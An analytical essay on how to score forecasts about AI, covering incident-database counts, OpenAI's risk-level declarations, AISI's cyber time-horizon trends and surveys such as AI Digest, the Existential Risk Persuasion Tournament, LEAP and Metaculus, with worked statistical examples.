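In a Poisson test, 260 incidents would be near-certain proof that the expected 200 was wrong. But if incidents come in clusters, 260 may be an ordinary bad year. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting distinct causes instead of incidents.

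The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, merges all reports of one event into a single incident, so a widely covered event counts only once. Separate events with the same cause still count as different incidents. The database relies heavily on a few people, one of whom compiles about half of its reports, so the count could fall sharply if that person stopped.

### Incidents that nobody has reported yet

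Insurers use the term "incurred but not reported" for claims from accidents that have happened but that customers haven't yet reported. They estimate these claims from how earlier years' counts grew as late reports arrived. Here is the same method applied to invented incident counts, assuming that all reports arrive within two years after the year of the incident.

| Year of incident | Recorded by end of 2024 | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | Estimated final count |
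|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| 2025 | | 150 | 240 | 300 |
| 2026 | | | 210 | 420 |

The counts for 2024 and 2025 each grew by a factor of 1.6 in the following year, and the 2024 count grew by a further factor of 1.25 the year after that. The estimate for 2025 is therefore 240 × 1.25 = 300, and the estimate for 2026 is 210 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 420. At the end of 2026, the database is still missing an estimated 270 incidents from 2025 and 2026.

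The latest totals show a fall from 240 to 210, but the estimated final counts show a rise of 40%. The newest estimate is the least reliable. If journalists and volunteers had become faster, so that the 210 were already 60% of the final count instead of half, the 2026 estimate would be 350.

### A forecast of 6 to 11 times more incidents

In January 2026 a team at a forecasting hackathon predicted that annual incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant factor each year, but let the growth rate change around 2021, when recorded incidents began to surge, and gave recent years extra weight. They scaled up the incomplete count for the latest year using typical monthly patterns, but left measuring reporting delays directly for later. They used a second model to divide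 the total among types of risk, with the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and system failures, and ran random simulations to get a 90% prediction interval.

The team tested the method by hindcasting 2022 to 2024. The method did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, but it didn't beat that average every time. Such an average is easy to beat when counts are growing. The team also used the hindcast errors to set the width of its intervals, so the same years can't be used to test that width independently.

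If the range covers five years, it implies annual growth of 43% to 62%. Growth of 35% a year would multiply the count by 4.5, and growth of 70% would multiply it by 14, both outside the range. The range seems too narrow for a count that depends on volunteers, press coverage and reporting laws. The forecasters acknowledge that they assumed steady growth and no effect from new policies.

A fair score would count incidents that happened in 2030, including those reported later, perhaps up to the end of 2032. The base year, 2025, should get the same two extra years for late reports. If only half of a year's incidents are in the database when the year ends, comparing a complete 2025 count with a 2030 count taken at the end of 2030 would make an eightfold rise look fourfold, and a correct forecast would be scored as wrong. The evaluator also has to archive the database's definition of an incident,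 since broadening it later would raise the count.

The evaluator can then treat the range as a lognormal distribution with a median of 8.1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 in natural logarithms, compute its CRPS in logarithms, and compare that with the CRPS of a trend line fixed today. Even so, the final result would be roughly one trial of one assumed growth rate.

A correct forecast wouldn't show that AI had become more dangerous to use, because usage may grow faster than incidents. If usage doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years. A 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded incidents over that period would then mean that recorded incidents per use fell by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

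### OpenAI's risk levels

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran between November 2024 and January 2025. Four questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher level of risk before any safety measures were applied than it had previously reported. Epoch AI later published the median forecasts and the outcomes.

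| Risk | Level in question | Median probability | Resolution | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Void | |

The average penalty is 0.26. If the three probabilities were right, the expected average would be 0.23, and the chance test gives a z of about 0.4. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecast. But three questions are too few to show whether the forecasts were good or bad. If the probabilities were right, all three events would have a 12% chance of happening if the questions were independent, and up to a 30% chance if the same progress drove them all.

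The resolution of the CBRN question is also open to dispute. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that has a category for biological and chemical risks instead of CBRN. In May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question would therefore resolve as ambiguous. But Epoch AI lists it as a yes, and comments that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of giving people with basic training meaningful help to create a CBRN threat.

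| Resolution of the CBRN question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.26 |
| Void | 0.14 |
| No | 0.12 |

The question, read strictly, was about what OpenAI would report on a scale it stopped using in April, so voiding it seems better. An evaluator should publish the 0.14 with the 0.26 beside it. The cyber and autonomy questions don't have this problem, because OpenAI had already rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy under the old framework.

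OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigning. Voiding the persuasion question is reasonable, but a rule of voiding questions about dropped categories could bias the scores. If companies tended to drop a category just before their models reached a higher level, most of the voided questions would otherwise have resolved yes, and forecasters who expected danger soon would get too little credit. The survey has no evidence that this happened with persuasion. A question about another company's scale should still name a fallback measure that the company doesn't control.

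### Precautionary declarations

A company may declare a high risk level because it has shown that its model is dangerous, or because it can't rule that out. A forecaster scored on declarations has to predict the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

Say a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can really help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the company will declare a high level 95% of the time. If it can't, the company will still do so half the time, because its tests can't settle the matter. The chance of a declaration is then

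0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 64%.

The chance that the model has the ability is 30%, but the chance that the company makes a declaration is 63.5%. A forecaster who answers 30% to a question about the declaration has confused the two events, and gets a penalty of 0.49 instead of 0.13 if the company makes one. The declaration is only modest evidence of danger, because it raises the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 45% (0.285/0.635).

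Companies also have a reason not to declare a high risk level, because doing so requires safeguards before release. Some respondents expected OpenAI to understate its risks for reasons like this. Epoch AI thinks these respondents overrated that incentive, but that the larger mistake was underestimating how much language models could help people who aren't biologists. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote in its report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

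Forecasters could answer one question about the company's declaration and a second about a measurement by someone else. The second could use measurements from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible ones, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing feasible instructions is still a long way from carrying them out, so whoever writes the second question would need to specify which of the two it covers.

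### The cyber trend that AISI revised

AISI also tracks a time horizon for cyberattack tasks, using METR's method. According to its trends report, the horizon doubled roughly every eight months between early 2023 and mid-2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its February 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. AISI doesn't present either rate as a forecast, but anyone who extrapolates from them needs to know why the estimate changed.

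New models account for part of the revision. AISI also moved the start of the trend from early 2023 to late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. It had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, whereas the published eight-month trend relied on experts' estimates. The new headline figure uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, but this can't explain the revision, because AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both rates.

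The new starting date could matter a great deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Changing the window alone cuts that study's doubling time by 42%, close to the 41% cut in AISI's revision. The two studies use different windows, so the match proves little, but the Lyptus result shows that a new window could produce a revision of this size without any new models.

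AISI could separate the causes by fitting both the old and the new set of models from each starting date. Suppose the old models gave eight months from 2023 and 5.5 months from late 2024, and adding the new models reduced the second figure to 4.7. The new window would then account for 2.5 months of the revision and the new models for 0.8. Choosing the shorter window changes an assumption, even though it may well be the better guide to current progress. AISI checked that no single model was responsible by leaving out each one in turn, which gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check doesn't test the choice of window.

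Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Their results were new data on the same set of tasks. AISI had estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Over the next seven months, the slower trend would have raised that to about half an hour and the faster one to 45 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

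The size of the jump is uncertain because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

More evidence came in December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the progress since April rapid, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'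 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing no evidence of a slowdown.

The prediction has no published probability, so it can't get a Brier score, and 12 successes by one model count as one outcome. The test also differed from AISI's plan. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a wrongly configured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the router fault alone didn't make the test easy. There were no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The evaluator should record a failed prediction, add a note about the router and ask for a run with the fault repaired.

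### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices it commonly sees. It told companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. If few attacks succeed because companies followed this advice, the warning may look exaggerated.

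Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding if companies do nothing and a 5% chance if they improve their defences. Suppose also that a more alarming forecast makes companies more likely to act, and that the chance that they act is twice the published probability p. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.30 − 2p × 0.25, or 0.30 − 0.5p.

| Published forecast | Chance that companies act | Chance of a successful attack | Expected Brier penalty |
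|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.210 |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 55% | 16% | 0.149 |
| 30% | 60% | 15% | 0.150 |

Only the 20% forecast is calibrated, because it accounts for how companies will react to it. Yet the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 27.5%, because the higher forecast prompts companies to make the attack less likely, and so easier to predict. The Brier score is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The 20% forecast also doesn't show companies the number they most need, which is the 30% chance of an attack if they do nothing.

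A forecaster can publish conditional forecasts, such as a 30% chance of an incident if companies don't act and 5% if they do, with a definition of "act". Once the outcome is known, the evaluator scores the forecast whose condition came true and voids the other. A frightening forecast can still help the forecaster by prompting companies to act, since the outcome is easier to predict when they do. Subtracting a reference forecaster's score for the same case removes that advantage.

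Conditional forecasts don't directly show what an action achieves, because governments tend to act when danger is high. Suppose danger is equally likely to be high or low. Without action, the chance of a disaster is 40% when danger is high and 5% when it is low, and action halves both figures. If governments act 90% of the time when danger is high and 10% of the time when it is low, the chance of a disaster is about 18% in cases with action and 8.5% in cases without. Both conditional forecasts would be correct, but a careless reader would conclude that action doubles the risk. Forecasters can limit this confusion by adding a measure of danger to the condition, such as a model's result on a named test.

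METR used conditions of this kind in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI did better than human researchers at month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the groups disagreed much less about what would follow from that result. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected it.

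The sample is tiny, but the method gives an evaluator a result to check before 2029. If AI passes the month-long test, superforecasters who stay near 8% will need to explain why. Forecasts of test results also have a practical advantage over forecasts of harm. Companies can reduce harm by repairing their own networks, but those repairs don't affect whether a model can break into AISI's network.

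## What scored AI forecasts have shown

Researchers have scored only a few large sets of AI forecasts. The most detailed recent one is the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The survey covered OpenAI's risk levels and seven numerical questions: the best scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

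### The AI Digest survey

Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior people who expected fast progress. They came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
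|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points. That baseline is easy to beat, and Epoch AI gives no trend forecast for comparison.

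The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was very close to the final score of 40.7%, partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and pooling the two groups gave 40%. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, whereas Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was closer to 18.7%.

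After Epoch AI first published the results, OSWorld's outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts were for a different test.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Of the 906 valid intervals, 77.5% contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. Excluding the revenue question raises the figure to 80%. The intervals covered only seven outcomes, so one surprise was enough to make the group look slightly overconfident. If the five benchmark questions had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as only 2.3 independent trials.

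People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, with a mean score of +0.059 against −0.014 on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Lifland, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest that human-level machines are on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But the later group could say the same of its own dates, because people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores imply.

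The leaderboard also mixed people with different information. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, but eighth of the 138 who answered before o3.

### The revenue miss

Respondents did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

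The AI Digest survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and we can apply the same factor to the December total.

| Step | Annualized revenue | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $16.0 billion | |
| Same growth from the December figure | $21.8 billion | 1.36 |
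| Outcome | $30.4 billion | 1.40 |

In proportional terms, the outdated baseline explains about half of the miss. The other half is experience variance, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025 instead of the expected 3.4-fold.

This breakdown assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as the December figure. If they knew it came from August and allowed for 16 months of growth, the same forecast implies revenue of $6.4 billion by December 2024, and the baseline would explain none of the miss. Most of the 33 written explanations are too vague to show which they did, though Epoch AI found that many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

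The remaining forecasting error concerns one year of growth at a few companies selling similar products. Several hundred people made it, but they were all forecasting the same outcome, so it counts as only one trial.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She overestimated public concern about AI and progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion according to her source.

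The forecaster first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor of about 3.8. With the corrected starting figure, the same factor would have given her $24 billion and removed around 60% of the miss in proportional terms.

Cotra has also published forecasts for 31 December 2026:

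| Quantity | Latest value when she wrote | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | Too long to measure, perhaps 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | | 169 | |
| Combined annualized revenue | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
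| Net favourability of AI | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index almost exactly matches an extrapolation of the index's previous rise of 15.5 points a year, so a good score on it would be no evidence that her judgement improves on the trend. She describes her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. An evaluator should score the $110 billion and note the discrepancy.

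Nearly 80% of her time-horizon forecast lies above 16 hours, where METR considers its version 1.1 measurements unreliable. She expected METR to add longer tasks and chose not to worry much about how they would change the measure. METR first added longer tasks in version 1.1, at the end of January 2026, so the evaluator has to decide which version to use to score the forecast.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. She counts research as nearly fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to try this, so someone will have to resolve the question by judgement.

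### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts and superforecasters differed widely on the likelihood of extinction. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

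Four of the results concerned AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the progress that occurred:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
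| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts made better forecasts of AI progress, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

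If the average correlation between the 38 questions was 0.1, they are equivalent to about eight independent questions, which is too few to rank groups this close.

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence against a relationship than it sounds, because a few dozen questions measure skill poorly. If the true correlation between skill and some view on risk were 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in short-run scores reflected lasting skill, the measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13. With 169 people, the standard error is 0.08, so a real relationship of that size could easily go undetected.

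More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large public sample in repeated waves since mid-2025. Most of its questions have distant deadlines, but there is already evidence to check a few forecasts against.

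In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

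A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Solving five out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62% for the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time.

The question was about the best score of any model. Because lucky runs raise the top score, the highest of many noisy scores is likely to exceed the best model's true ability. The experts' forecast was too low for the question as written, but part of the error may come from overlooking this effect.

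In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year, when the current figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of those medians, with more than seven months to go. The forecasts therefore look likely to be too low.

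The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from a 1.5-hour horizon to 3.4 hours by December takes 1.2 doublings in about eight months. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, which allows three to four years for the next 1.2 doublings. Medians from separate questions don't have to form a single consistent forecast, and some panellists may have expected an abrupt slowdown. Still, it would be worth asking the experts why progress should become about five times slower.

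Between the panel's first wave and this one, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the panellists stayed within one point of their earlier rating.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first wave, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that the figure was a predicted vote share.

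Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody votes "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. The expected share of "rapid" votes is then 60%, but the most likely share is 100%. Another panellist might be certain that opinion will split and that 60% will vote "rapid". Both could answer 60%, although only the first has given a 60% probability to unmistakably rapid progress. The institute accepted the objection and changed its report to describe the 23% as a share of panellists. An evaluator should score that answer as a forecast of the share when the question resolves.

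Critics also objected to the wording. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents had no option for less progress than this, and critics worried that calling so much progress "slow" would make faster progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply addresses the missing option but not the labels' possible effect on answers. Giving random halves of the panel different scenarios would measure that effect.

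In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a similar complaint about a later wave. It says the institute's summary called the superforecasters "bullish" about AI forecasters when the full report was more nuanced. An evaluator should therefore work from the question and the raw answers.

### The 2016 expert survey

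Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song or transcribing speech. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of them by early 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied that about 9 would be done by then.

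The experts' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Multiplying or dividing the time they expected every task to take by 1.5 would have given scores of 0.26 and 0.27, though Levermore's summary and main text disagree about which score belongs to which change. Randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

But giving every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts' skill against that baseline is only about 0.12.

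Levermore's rounding also makes the comparison with stretched dates less informative. He rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%. A task with even odds after five years counted as 50% at the scoring date, 5.5 years after the survey. If the experts had expected the task to take 1.2 times as long, it would have counted as 10%, and its penalty would have risen from 0.25 to 0.81 if AI could do the task by the scoring date. Three or four such tasks are enough to raise the average from 0.19 to 0.25, the score he reports for that stretch.

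The close match between nine and ten is also weak evidence. If the tasks were independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. An average correlation of 0.1 between tasks would double that, and anything from 1 to 18 successes would be unsurprising. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and slower in robotics and games, so the total was close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

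### Metaculus' AI questions

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. The mean log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about numbers and dates. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the question's allowed range would score zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better.

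The comparison with 2.17 suggests that AI is unusually hard to forecast, but the score depends on the range the question writer chose. Doubling a range without changing the forecast adds log 2 to the score, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Forecasts on AI questions with narrower ranges would therefore score worse even if the forecasters were just as good.

Prieto found no overall bias in the forecasts. Benchmark results tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. He doubts that we can learn much about AI from the last two measures. The computing questions covered a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

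Metaculus published its own analysis of a larger set of AI questions that year. Its Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. On 88 questions about numbers or dates, its CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly. Metaculus calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck would produce the lead on those 88 questions, but it treated the questions as independent. If their average correlation was 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about nine independent questions, and a lead of three standard errors would shrink to about one.

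Most of the tournament questions had resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Metaculus' later AI tournaments mostly test how well AI programs forecast events in general, so their results don't show how well people forecast AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters stayed ahead of the programs in all four quarters to mid-2025, although one lead was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark has the same limitation. By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark.

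### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term AI progress. Its evidence includes contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that performance on benchmarks such as MATH was in the far right tail of the predicted distributions.

The other scored forecasts support the claim for some types of question but not for others.

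| Type of question | Outcome above forecast | Close, or no clear bias | Outcome below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and AI tasks | Steinhardt's contests; the 2022 tournament; Metaculus' benchmark questions; LEAP's coding question; Cybench and OSWorld in the AI Digest survey | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey; the 2016 survey | SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey; most of Cotra's 2025 benchmarks |
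| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest survey; Cotra | | |
| Other economic indicators | | Metaculus | |
| Computing power and paper counts | | | Metaculus |
| Public concern | | | AI Digest survey; Cotra |

AI progress in 2025 was also slower than AI 2027 had depicted. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress therefore comes from benchmarks and revenue, and it is much stronger for benchmark forecasts made before 2023 than for those made at the end of 2024.

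Many of the benchmark misses have the same causes. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, so some outcomes are counted twice. Metaculus' benchmark questions covered much of the same period, when larger language models improved quickly on many tests. The Olympiad and LiveCodeBench results came later and were probably due largely to models trained to reason step by step. If we count these as two shared shocks, each equally likely to make AI progress faster or slower than forecast, both would make it faster a quarter of the time.

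More benchmarks from the same years would add little evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources, and that new versions of benchmarks didn't always use the same scale as the old ones.

But counting the directions of the misses ignores how surprised the forecasters were. The chance that all four of the tournament's AI outcomes happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, however closely the outcomes are connected. That chance was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' own numbers and at most 8.6% by the experts'. The superforecasters' figure is fairly strong evidence that they gave too little probability to rapid progress, but it is weaker than it looks because the institute highlighted these four outcomes from a larger set. If the 38 resolved questions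 were equivalent to ten independent ones, there was about a 21% chance of at least one 2.3% surprise.

A common shock, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, explains why so many forecasts missed together, but the forecasters could have allowed for one. A forecaster who gave such a jump a 20% chance could attribute the miss to luck, while one who gave it a 2% chance probably underestimated how often jumps happen. Steinhardt's results suggest that his forecasters also made this error, since the outcomes fell far out in the tails of their forecasts.

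It is less clear whether experts or forecasters underestimate AI progress more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated it more in Steinhardt's contests, but superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

Widening the upper end of the distribution is a safer response than raising every forecast, because it allows for another jump without assuming that one will happen every year. Increasing each predicted gain in the AI Digest survey by a quarter would have reduced the average error from 10 points to 8, improving the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsening those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The same correction would have made Cotra's forecasts worse on most benchmarks, because they were already too high.
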